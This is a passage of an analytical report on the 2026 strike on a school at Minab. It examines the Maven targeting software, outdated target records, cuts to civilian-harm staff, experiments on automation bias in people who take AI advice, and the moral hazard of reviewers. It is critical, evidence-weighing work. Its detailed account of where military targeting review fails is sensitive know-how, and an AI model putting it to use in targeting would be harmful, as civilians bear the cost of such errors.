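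Even a lawyer who reads "Guard naval facility" has no reason to apply the legal presumption that protects schools in case of doubt, because the description does not mention a school. The duty to verify is more useful here, since a lawyer who knows nothing about Minab can still ask how recently anyone confirmed what the building was used for.

If human review works only when the record is right, it does not protect against a wrong record. Military experts told Albergotti that staff would have taken the site off the list had anyone identified it as a school, and there is no good reason to doubt this. A defender of human review might therefore blame the database rather than the reviewers. Reviewers may also have removed other schools and clinics from the same list without anyone outside hearing about it, so we cannot tell from one strike how often review works.

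### Was there time to use it?

The order for an overwhelming first attack, on more than 1,000 targets in a day, left very little time. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, staff used Maven to cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and had to fit work that would once have taken weeks or months into days.

Haste is a strong explanation for what happened in late February, but it does not explain why staff had not corrected the school's entry in any quiet month since 2019. Kaine wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target", and asked what procedure, if any, analysts have for reporting such concerns. Jack Shanahan, Maven's first director, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting was a dying career field and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

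CNN's report does more to weaken the third premise. According to Straight Arrow News, three sources said the Pentagon's targeting systems had marked some Iranian records as out of date and in need of review, and that senior commanders approved some of those strikes anyway. Two sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that analysts could not update all the information before the war began. If this is right, warnings about the records did reach people with the authority to wait.

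This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account, in which staff relied on Maven to warn them. The warnings may have appeared in the databases but not in Maven, and people who worked mainly in Maven may have taken the absence of a warning to mean there was no problem. Nobody has confirmed this.

We also do not know how many of the thousand records had a warning. If 900 did, a commander would have learned almost nothing about the school in particular from the warning, but if 30 did, a small team could have checked them all in an afternoon.

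Even checking every target would have been possible. Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes to compare the newest commercial image of a building with the one in its file and to look the place up in a stored copy of public maps and business listings, since a thousand online searches could give the plan away. For 1,000 targets, this takes about 167 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 14 people. Some cases would take much longer, and moving targets would need a different method. But this first check would have had a fair chance of revealing a football pitch beside a naval base.

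Most of the people best placed to check for civilians had gone. In 2022 the Pentagon had set up a programme to reduce civilian harm, with duties that included mapping where civilians were before an attack. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a few of the posts. According to the officials in the Los Angeles Times, no member of the team reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was customary but not compulsory, and Central Command had also decided to leave the team out of its planning.

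Those officials were unsure whether the team would have noticed the school. In a team of ten, each person would have had about 100 targets to check in a few days. But the team would have started by asking who lived and worked on the block, while everyone else asked whether this was the building in the file, so its analysts would have had more reason to look for a school. The team would also have considered less dangerous ways to carry out a strike. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were in the school when the missiles hit, and at night there would probably have been none.

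Central Command may also have skipped target vetting, which American doctrine makes optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether this included formal vetting. Bryant says in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* that nobody verified what was happening on the ground. If staff had vetted the site against the same old record and imagery, they could easily have approved it.

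The old record is the only cause that was almost certainly necessary for the strike. The other causes matter because each removed a chance to notice that the record was out of date. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the inquiry's preliminary findings could not be reduced to "a blameless mistake", because attackers have a duty to take feasible precautions even if they do not intend to hit a school.

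### What Central Command changed

Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command has also added more intelligence from publicly available sources and tightened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike.

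The value of the AI review depends on what the model reads. If it rereads only the target file, it has the same evidence as the people before it. It might flag that the newest source is seven years old, which would be very valuable, but it cannot detect a mistake that every document in the file shares. If it can also search the databases that had no link to MIDB, it could find evidence like the 2019 note that the reviewer had not seen. The public summary does not list the databases the model can search.

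Open-source information is more likely to be independent, because the owner of a business listing or a school website did not copy it from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon body that oversees MIDB. But such sources can also be wrong. 404 Media's *U.S. Denies Picking Bombing Targets From Random Twitter Accounts* describes an anonymous amateur on Twitter who mistook a quarry in Yemen for an underground base of the Houthis, the armed group the United States was bombing. Days later, a strike on the quarry reportedly killed eight people. Central Command denied relying on the posts, and a defence official said the military does not choose targets from such accounts.

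A headquarters could limit this danger by using open sources only to suspend target nominations. A listing for a school would suspend a nomination until someone had checked it, but no one could nominate a target based on a stranger's post about a secret base. A false report would then usually lead to delay and a missed target rather than civilian deaths. The rule would still not protect a village clinic that has never appeared online.

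Refreshing a target could add the most if it means taking a new image, because one new image can overturn a confident old label. If it means reopening the file and confirming it, that had already been done for the Minab target.

Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases, a weakness that remains from 2019. When it flags an anomaly, a person has to get the correction into MIDB, or the next user will find the old entry. The analyst's note was lost in this kind of gap between two systems.

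The only public evidence so far that the changes work is one unnamed person's statement in the Los Angeles Times that the new functions have caught some anomalies. We cannot tell whether this is a good result without knowing how many errors there were to catch. It also matters whether people keep checking for themselves. Suppose that reviewers alone catch 50% of stale records and the software catches 40%. If the two work independently, 30% of stale records get past both. If the reviewers leave the job to the software, 60% get through, which is more than the 50% that reviewers missed on their own.

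### What people know and what they lose behind a screen

The idea that people have context covers several kinds of knowledge, and they did not fail in the same way at Minab.

Every parent in the town knew about the school, and the 2019 analyst knew at least that the site had changed. The reviewers at Central Command, which has its headquarters in Florida, knew neither fact unless someone had told them. They were no better placed than the software to find out, and perhaps worse placed, because a program could have searched Iranian websites faster.

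The planners knew the purpose of the strikes. They wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's navy was high on their list. Someone who knows this purpose can ask how hitting a particular building would serve it. The answer is fairly obvious for a pier or a radar station. It should have been less obvious for a two-storey building at the edge of the compound, but the label "Guard facility" made it look as if someone had already answered the question.

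The reviewers seem to have had the legal and moral knowledge they needed. They knew without having to be taught that they must not attack a school, and if the experts who spoke to Albergotti are right, they would have acted on that knowledge. Such knowledge is the strongest reason to keep people in these decisions, but it helps only if the person deciding knows that the target is a school.

A screen can also omit what an earlier reader of the file knew. The person who first classified the site presumably knew why, and how good the evidence was at the time. Years later, a reviewer sees the classification without the reasons or the analyst's doubt. A display could restore some of this by keeping every unresolved remark attached to the entry and by showing when anyone last confirmed what a building was for, separately from when the entry was last edited.

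Reviewers can recover some of the missing context by asking when someone last looked at the place and who disagreed. No published account shows whether anyone asked these questions about Minab.

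## How people respond to a model's advice: the experiments

At Minab, staff may have relied on Maven to warn them about old records. Researchers have studied this kind of mistake for decades in pilots, doctors and others who use automated aids. More recently, a few have studied military tasks, in one case with future army officers.

### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias, or accepting a system's output against the evidence, takes two forms. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when an analyst who has seen patients at a building's door changes its record from "clinic" to "store" because the model labelled it a store. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no alert, as staff at Minab may have done.

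Algorithm aversion means rejecting a system's output that should have been accepted. This can also harm civilians. If a model correctly marks a building as a probable clinic, but the analyst dismisses the label because the software was wrong last week, the building stays on the target list.

An analyst can reduce both mistakes, accepting wrong labels and rejecting correct ones, by checking each label against other evidence. An analyst who accepts every label catches no errors, and one who rejects every label discards the correct ones too. An analyst who has no other evidence and accepts a wrong label is badly equipped rather than biased, although experiments often count this as bias.

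The usual military example of a commission error comes from 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, Patriot units had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The other nine American Patriot engagements during the invasion of Iraq hit ballistic missiles.

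Real threats were rare. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites an official count of nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days, against 41,000 aircraft sorties. Suppose that each sortie passed a battery once, and that the system mistook only one aircraft in 10,000 for a missile. It would then give about four false alarms and nine correct ones. A crew that trusted every "missile" label would be wrong roughly three times in ten, even though the system was 99.99% accurate on aircraft.

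Automation bias was only part of what went wrong. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, there was no single cause for the loss of the Tornado, which was returning to its base when the battery fired under self-defence rules. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, according to Brookings, so the crew had fewer ways to check. Drawing on more than 35 years of work with army air-defence systems, Hawley (2017) concluded in *Patriot Wars* that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system" (quoted in Breaking Defense).

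The standard example of the opposite mistake is the cruiser USS Vincennes's shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, which killed all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The US Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim, that the ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code while crew members reported a descending fighter.

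The crew may therefore have misread the display rather than distrusted it. More experience with the software can reduce unwarranted distrust, but people who misread it under stress need a clearer display.

### The nine-country experiment

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants used a guide to an aircraft's identifying features to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

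Participants practised five times without a time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right. They then did ten timed rounds, five easier and five harder, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly obscured aircraft. After answering, they usually received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The instructions described this adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

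Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. After advice from the AI, the predicted switching rate varied with a combined index of people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. The rate was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, rose to a peak of 25%, and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about something overrate their understanding of it. In their view, complete beginners are wary of AI, people with some background trust it too much, and those with the most background come closest to the right level of trust.

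The curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks. It shows how often people switched answers, regardless of whether the advice was right, and switching to a correct answer is not a bias. The fall at the high end of the index also depends on relatively few people, because three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 out of 1. The statistical model behind the curve explains very little of the variation between answers.

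A supplementary analysis counts only the switches that corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one, which makes it more informative. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of these switches that were corrections rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. Those who knew more about AI were better at choosing when to accept its advice, although the experiment cannot show that their knowledge was the cause.

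### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains army officers. They emailed the survey to 529 cadets in a required international relations course, and 236 completed it for a bonus of 0.1% of the course's points. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

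The main analysis covers advice from the AI in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the guide. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, and the young members of the public in 9.0%. The paper also reports a regression that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and knowledge of AI. It predicts rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap.

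The second pair of rates is about twice the first mainly because the denominators differ. The regression uses 870 trials, all with wrong advice. The lower rates seem to use every easy trial with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. With 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in 45% of rounds, there should be about 1,580 such trials, and the paper reports 1,592. The same calculation for the cadets gives about 519, and the paper reports 516. Including trials with right advice lowers the rate because those trials have no wrong advice to follow.

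| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials behind the lower rates | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials in which people followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of wrong-advice trials, if half the advice was wrong | 7.8% | 18.0% |

The last row is an estimate, not a figure from the paper, but it is very close to the regression's predictions. The higher rates therefore measure the more useful quantity, how often people follow wrong AI advice. By either set of rates, the cadets did so less than half as often as the public.

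### What the "aversion" rate measures

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's. They conclude that both groups were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice, and that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them less averse to algorithms. If this is right, officers would ignore correct warnings nearly half the time.

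But the rate probably includes many cases in which the participant did not reject the AI's advice. The paper counts a trial as aversion when the advice was right and the participant did not switch. It describes limiting the analysis to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the trial counts look too high for that. If the counts include every easy trial with AI advice, a cadet who correctly answered "friendly", got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as averse to algorithms. This is an inference from the counts. The paper has no separate category for advice that matched the first answer, and its appendix does not resolve the question.

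A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The assumptions are that half of the AI's advice was right, that first answers were right as often as in practice (77% for cadets and 52% for the public), and that nobody abandoned an answer the AI had confirmed. About 199 of the cadets' 229 "aversion" trials would then be simple agreement, leaving 30 real rejections out of 59 chances to accept a correction, or 51%. For the public, the same steps give 304 rejections out of 382 chances, or 80%.

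Counting agreement as rejection inflates the published rate of 44–45%, but including trials with wrong advice in the denominator reduces it, so the true rate could be higher. Cadets may also have been less averse to the advice than the public, a difference the paper did not find. These estimates are uncertain because the timed rounds were harder than the practice. If the cadets' first answers were right only 65% of the time, their rejection rate would be 68%.

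The finding on automation bias is more robust. Wrong advice can mislead a person only if their first answer was right, and the cadets' first answers were probably right more often. Under the same assumptions, wrong advice misled cadets in about 10% of the cases where it could have, compared with 35% for the public.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of aversion cannot separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's own first answer. The supplementary analysis in the nine-country study accounted for the first answer, so reanalysing the West Point data the same way could probably separate the two.

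### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and exposure to AI as explanations, but say they cannot prove this. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did and were warier of it. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while among the public agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points.

The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. The public's practice score of 52% is barely better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's. Skill at the task might therefore explain the gap without any difference in attitudes to software. The regression gives some evidence against this, because the cadets' advantage remained after adjusting for practice scores. But knowledge of AI made no significant difference in the regression,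 which weakens the paper's preferred explanation.

The groups also differed in other ways. Most cadets were men, while most of the comparison group were women. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and ChatGPT came into wide use between the two surveys. Kahn and colleagues argue that the dates don't matter because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, but they accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI comes from the later date.

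Calling the adviser an "AI" made little difference. Cadets switched after 6.5% of AI recommendations and 6.1% of recommendations from a human analyst, while the public switched after 12.1% and 11.1%. (The paper's summary tables give higher overall switching rates, 14% and 23%, without explaining the difference.) The apparent automation bias here may largely be a willingness to take advice from anyone.

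The description of the adviser's training mattered more to the cadets. They switched after 8.5% of recommendations from an adviser with "extensive testing and training" and 4.6% from one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. The description did not predict whether the advice was right in this experiment, so the cadets were trusting the description itself. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-founded trust, and preferring a tested system is usually sensible. An officer who hears that a targeting model has passed extensive tests, but cannot see the results, is in much the same position as the cadets.

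The experiment did not test errors of omission, the kind of mistake that may have mattered most at Minab. In rounds without advice, participants could not revisit their first answer, so nobody had to notice a problem that the AI had failed to mention. The task also took seconds and had a correct answer that people could see, unlike judging whether a building has changed its use.

### The Air Force's planning trials

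In 2025 the US Air Force compared software with serving personnel in three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The experiments tested planning rather than identification. In DASH 2, held near Las Vegas that summer, seven teams of developers had two weeks to build tools that match available weapons to targets.

Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports recommendations in under ten seconds and accuracy "on par with human performance". Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the project as the Space Force's representative, was more cautious. He says in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds while people took 16 minutes to produce three, but that the software's plans "weren't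 necessarily completely viable". According to Breaking Defense, he told reporters that the errors were subtle, which makes them harder for a tired reviewer to catch.

Both accounts could be true, because software can match people's accuracy and still produce many bad plans if the people make many mistakes too. Henley mentions a case in which 70% of recommendations were valid and one change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, for about 20 problems. If 70% of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be invalid. A person who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need 50 hours to check all 6,000.

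In September, DASH 3 gave American, Canadian and British personnel broader problems, such as moving aircraft away from a damaged base or protecting a drifting ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the plans from the best machine were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. People typically took about 19 minutes, while the software took less than a minute.

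The gap is large, but it compares the best of several tools with the ordinary performance of people. Some tools will score higher than others by luck. If seven tools each had a true validity rate of 80% and the Air Force judged 30 plans from each, the best score would average about 90%. The Air Force has not published the scores of the other tools or of the best human team, so outsiders can't tell how typical either figure is.

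The winning tool also had a lot of human help. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, told reporters that its developers had reformatted the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for it. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports that people and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people often forgot or misremembered it. The organisers deliberately put them under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

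This is an advantage for the software, because wars also involve stress and unfamiliar problems. But a headquarters rarely has time to reformat its data for a particular tool before each decision. Weather was also a weak point of the test. Some of the errors in DASH 2 came from ignoring it, and DASH 3 did not fully simulate it. People added effects such as a closed airfield by hand. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

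The Air Force intends people to work with these tools, but comparing a machine with people does not show how well they would perform together. The teams in DASH 2 worked with the software, but the official account gives no separate score for them. One participant in DASH 3, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, was sceptical at first but came to trust the software after seeing outputs she called "80% solutions". Her trust may have been justified, but the accounts do not report how many of the bad plans the participants caught.

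### Do people and AI beat the better of the two?

The largest body of evidence on how people respond to a model's advice comes from outside the military. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

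Teams of people and models did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. The losses occurred mainly in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as an analyst does when labelling something "military" or "civilian".

The result also depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a single experimental design applied to different tasks:

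| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The experiments suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People identifying birds could recognise many of the AI's mistakes, while people reading hotel reviews often overruled it when it was right.

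If the old accuracy figures for Maven (60%) and army analysts (84%) still hold, this pattern suggests that an analyst using Maven would do better than either alone. If a newer model is now more accurate than the analysts, human review might make its labels less accurate on average, and in that case accuracy alone would not justify the review.

These findings do not show that armed forces should remove the human reviewer. Vaccaro and colleagues note that where law, safety or ethics rules out full automation, human-AI teams should be compared with people working alone, and AI helped by that measure. An average score also counts all mistakes equally. A reviewer who adds several false alarms but prevents one strike on a clinic could lower a team's accuracy and still be well worth keeping.

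Most of those experiments predate the wide use of language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI in October, using almost entirely different studies. Across 420 papers, teams outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the smaller set of results that also measured the AI alone, teams fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. More capable AI has not eliminated this shortfall, at least on average.

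AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. The agents may have misread some experiments, so it is reassuring that the results agree with those of the earlier, conventional review. Results varied greatly between experiments in both reviews, so neither average predicts what would happen in a particular headquarters.

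Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the typical experiment is unfair to people because it gives them little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They found that a typical study in the 74 papers from the 2024 review had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten of the papers included any condition with feedback.

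When people received both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, teams tended to beat the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.30, although the range of uncertainty included no gain. With explanations but no feedback, teams fell clearly short of it, by 0.31. An explanation seems to help mainly when people can find out later whether it was good. But no study in the set varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between the studies might explain the result.

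The objection is a good one, but it is only partly reassuring about targeting. Feedback works best when it is prompt and accurate, and an analyst who labels a building may never learn what was inside it. A headquarters could mix test cases with known answers into the daily work, which would give analysts the feedback they seldom get from real targets.

### What training and better displays have achieved

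The West Point result is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues did not randomly assign people to military training, so the study cannot show whether the training caused the result. The nine-country study likewise found an association between knowledge of AI and good use of advice, but it did not measure the effect of a course.

Case studies suggest that an organisation's habits also matter. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the army's use of Patriot with the navy's use of Aegis, and concludes that doctrine, training and certification can build automation bias into the way a force uses its technology. It adds that accidents can still happen even when efforts to reduce the bias succeed. The Vincennes was an Aegis ship, so one service cannot simply copy the other's practices.

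More accurate software may make people less careful. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Someone who has checked 200 correct labels has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. A force therefore cannot assume that reviewers who caught an old model's errors will catch the rarer errors of a better one.

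Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti which found that the most effective display designs encourage people to think critically and check for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from showing explanations or the AI's confidence. The 2026 update found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, which is an easier standard than beating the better of the person and the AI.

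Telling people where a system fails looks more promising than explaining each answer. In an experiment cited by Berger and colleagues, Tobias Rieger and others found that explaining an AI's weaknesses improved the joint performance of people and AI in a control task. For an imagery analyst, the equivalent would be a warning on snowy images that the model does badly in snow.

Changing how people and models divide the work may help more than changing how the model's advice is displayed. In the 2024 meta-analysis, only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task, too few for a firm conclusion. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results, relative both to people alone and to whichever of the person or AI did better alone. In target work, a model could search for physical changes to a building while an analyst used other sources to find out what people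 used it for. The analyst would then have evidence to challenge the model. Another option is to combine the person's and the model's independent judgements by formula, which Berger and colleagues report reliably produces better results than either alone. This works only if the person judges before seeing the model's answer, which also guards against anchoring.

None of these measures helps if the operator is following orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that when staff trust software more than its accuracy warrants because they are following procedures, the fault lies with the senior people who wrote those procedures, not with the operators' judgement. They apply this to Israel's use of Lavender. Citing a 2024 Washington Post investigation, they think the early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence commanders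 had accepted. The officers who spoke to +972 described both short checks and an error rate their superiors had accepted. An analyst trained to question every label could not have changed that error rate without permission to reject more names.

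## Moral hazard when the model supplies the assessment

Training can teach people to recognise a bad assessment, but they still have to make the effort to check it, and most of the harm from a missed error may fall on someone else. Economists use the term moral hazard, which comes from insurance, for taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss. A driver whose policy covers theft has less reason to lock the car, and the insurer cannot always check that it is locked. The economist Mark Pauly argued in 1968 that patients who use more medical care once they have insurance are responding rationally to a changed price, so moral hazard does not require bad character.

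A reviewer who approves a wrong assessment can say that the software produced it or that the database was old, and both explanations may be true. If superiors accept them, the reviewer risks little by skipping the check, even though an error could kill people in a targeted building.

### Four problems that look alike

Suppose software labels a clinic as a store, a reviewer accepts the label and a missile hits the clinic. If the reviewer could have checked the label but didn't, because nobody would ask about it afterwards, the problem is moral hazard. If the reviewer wanted to get it right but trusted the label too much, the problem is automation bias.

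It may also be that nobody deserves the blame. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described how a learning machine can cause harm that its makers could not predict and its users could not control, so blaming any of them would be unfair. He called this a "responsibility gap".

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

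One case can involve both a responsibility gap and a crumple zone. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole* (2026) imagines software that mistakes a hospital for a command centre, and asks whether to blame the commander, the analyst or the programmer who wrote the algorithm years earlier. The article argues that the whole burden falls by default on the final operator, who may have had neither the time nor the information to contest the recommendation. Threatening this operator with harsher punishment might reduce moral hazard, but it would worsen the crumple zone.

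### How much checking is worth the effort

A small calculation shows how these problems differ. An assessment is wrong with probability p, and a wrong one that gets through causes a loss L. The reviewer bears a share s of that loss, through punishment, a damaged career or a bad conscience. The reviewer chooses an effort e, which is the chance of catching an error if there is one. Effort costs ke²/2, so each extra bit of checking costs more than the last, and k measures how hard checking is. The reviewer's expected cost is

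p(1 − e)sL + ke²/2.

This cost is lowest where a little more effort would cost the reviewer exactly as much as it saved, which gives

e = psL/k, up to a maximum of 1.

In the table, L is 100 and k is 5. The total cost counts the whole loss, whoever bears it, plus the reviewer's effort.

| Error probability p | Reviewer's share s | Effort e | Cases that pass with an error | Total cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
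| 5% | 1 | 1 | 0% | 2.5 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.5% | 3.7 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8% | 0.9 |

When the reviewer's share falls from 1 to 0.3, the reviewer makes less effort and 3.5% of cases pass with an error. This moral hazard raises the total cost.

If the software improves instead, so that only 1% of assessments are wrong, a reviewer who bears the entire loss also checks less. Errors then pass in 0.8% of cases, where none did before. But the reviewer has not shifted any of the loss to others, and the total burden of checking and errors falls. Economists call this rational inattention. Attention takes effort, so people give less of it where they expect to find little.

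This result depends on the value of L. If a headquarters values civilian lives more highly and sets L at 500, a fully responsible reviewer makes the maximum effort even when only 1% of assessments are wrong. Moderately good software can let more errors through than either bad or excellent software. With L at 100 and s at 1, the share of cases that pass with an error peaks at 1.25%, when 2.5% of assessments are wrong.

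Automation bias is a wrong belief about p in this calculation. A reviewer who thinks 1% of assessments are wrong, when the true figure is 5%, exerts an effort of 0.2 and misses errors in 4% of cases. In a crumple zone, s is high but k is very large, so the operator takes the blame for errors that no reasonable effort would have caught.

The formula assumes that more effort finds more errors, which is often untrue when reviewers have only one old file, as at Minab. It also assumes that people decide how carefully to check by weighing what they personally stand to gain or lose, though many officers would check carefully even if nobody could punish them. No published experiment seems to have varied how much blame officers faced for approving an AI system's target assessments, so there is no direct measure of how strongly they would respond.

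### What each party stands to lose

The operator works closest to the evidence but does not approve the strike, and may reasonably expect the approver to take the blame for a mistake. Adding reviewers can further weaken the incentive to check. Suppose two people check the same case independently and each bears half the loss from an error. Neither gains from catching an error the other would have caught, so with p at 5% each settles on an effort of one third. Both then miss four in nine errors, and 2.2% of all cases pass with an error, whereas a single reviewer who bore the whole loss would have let none through.

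The approver bears more of the blame but finds it harder to check the assessment, because a one-page brief leaves out most of the evidence. Commanders may also want speed. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment*, Branka Marijan of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, includes "institutional incentives that reward speed and efficiency" among the things that shape a decision long before approval. A headquarters can count by evening the targets it struck, while a mistake may take months to confirm.

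The people who maintain the target database have the weakest incentive to check its entries. An analyst who leaves an old entry alone saves an hour now, and any harm may come years later in a different command. The former officials who spoke to Albergotti blamed the Minab strike on the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. If they all share the blame equally, it gives each of them almost no reason to recheck an old entry.

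The vendor earns money when the armed forces adopt its product. Palantir denies responsibility for the data in Maven, but it told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians", according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since good software can protect civilians and still receive bad data. Together, though, they let the company take credit for civilian safety while bearing little liability for civilian harm. American courts have also limited what victims can claim. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit brought by relatives of people who died on Iran Air Flight 655 against the United States and the makers of the Aegis system.

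Political leaders decide how many people check targets and how fast a campaign goes. They may lose votes over a mistake, but only if voters hear about it. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) reports that press releases from US Africa Command (AFRICOM) no longer give complete information and sometimes omit both the area of the strike and any assessment of casualties. Secrecy may protect an operation, but it also reduces the consequences leaders face for mistakes.

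### Cutting the staff who looked for civilians

In early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's staff for preventing and investigating civilian harm from about 200 to fewer than 40, according to the Czech news site natoaktual.cz, summarising a Politico report. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the Pentagon's main office for this work, went from 40 staff to nine, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, citing The Intercept. The remaining staff said they were not allowed to investigate incidents such as the Minab strike.

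The New Republic's headline goes further than its evidence. A defence official claimed the Maven Smart System offers a "better layer of protection" for civilians. That claim shows at least one official now regards the software as a substitute for the staff, but not that Hegseth cut the staff for that reason. General Michael Kurilla, who had championed Maven in the army and was then head of Central Command, warned against closing the centre, according to natoaktual.cz. He evidently did not think the software made it unnecessary.

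The Pentagon replied that it was reviewing how these offices were organised and would move their functions into the combatant commands. That could be an improvement, because an adviser who sits with the planners can object before a strike. But Central Command, which is a combatant command, had lost most of its team.

Nobody has published figures showing that Maven has greatly reduced the number of wrong assessments, which might justify cutting the number of checkers. The cuts also made checking harder for everyone else, because an approver who wondered whether families lived on a block had fewer people to ask.

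This was moral hazard if the leaders never asked whether the software protected civilians better, because civilian deaths abroad would have few consequences for them. If they sincerely thought that it did, they may have misjudged it. The public record does not show whether they asked or what they believed.

The armed forces may also bear more of the loss than the cuts imply. Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other Democrats wrote to Hegseth in July 2026 that hitting the wrong targets wastes munitions, damages alliances and prolongs conflicts. Wes Bryant, who used to lead civilian harm assessment at the centre, told Politico that forces that kill fewer civilians usually put more of their resources into fighting the enemy.

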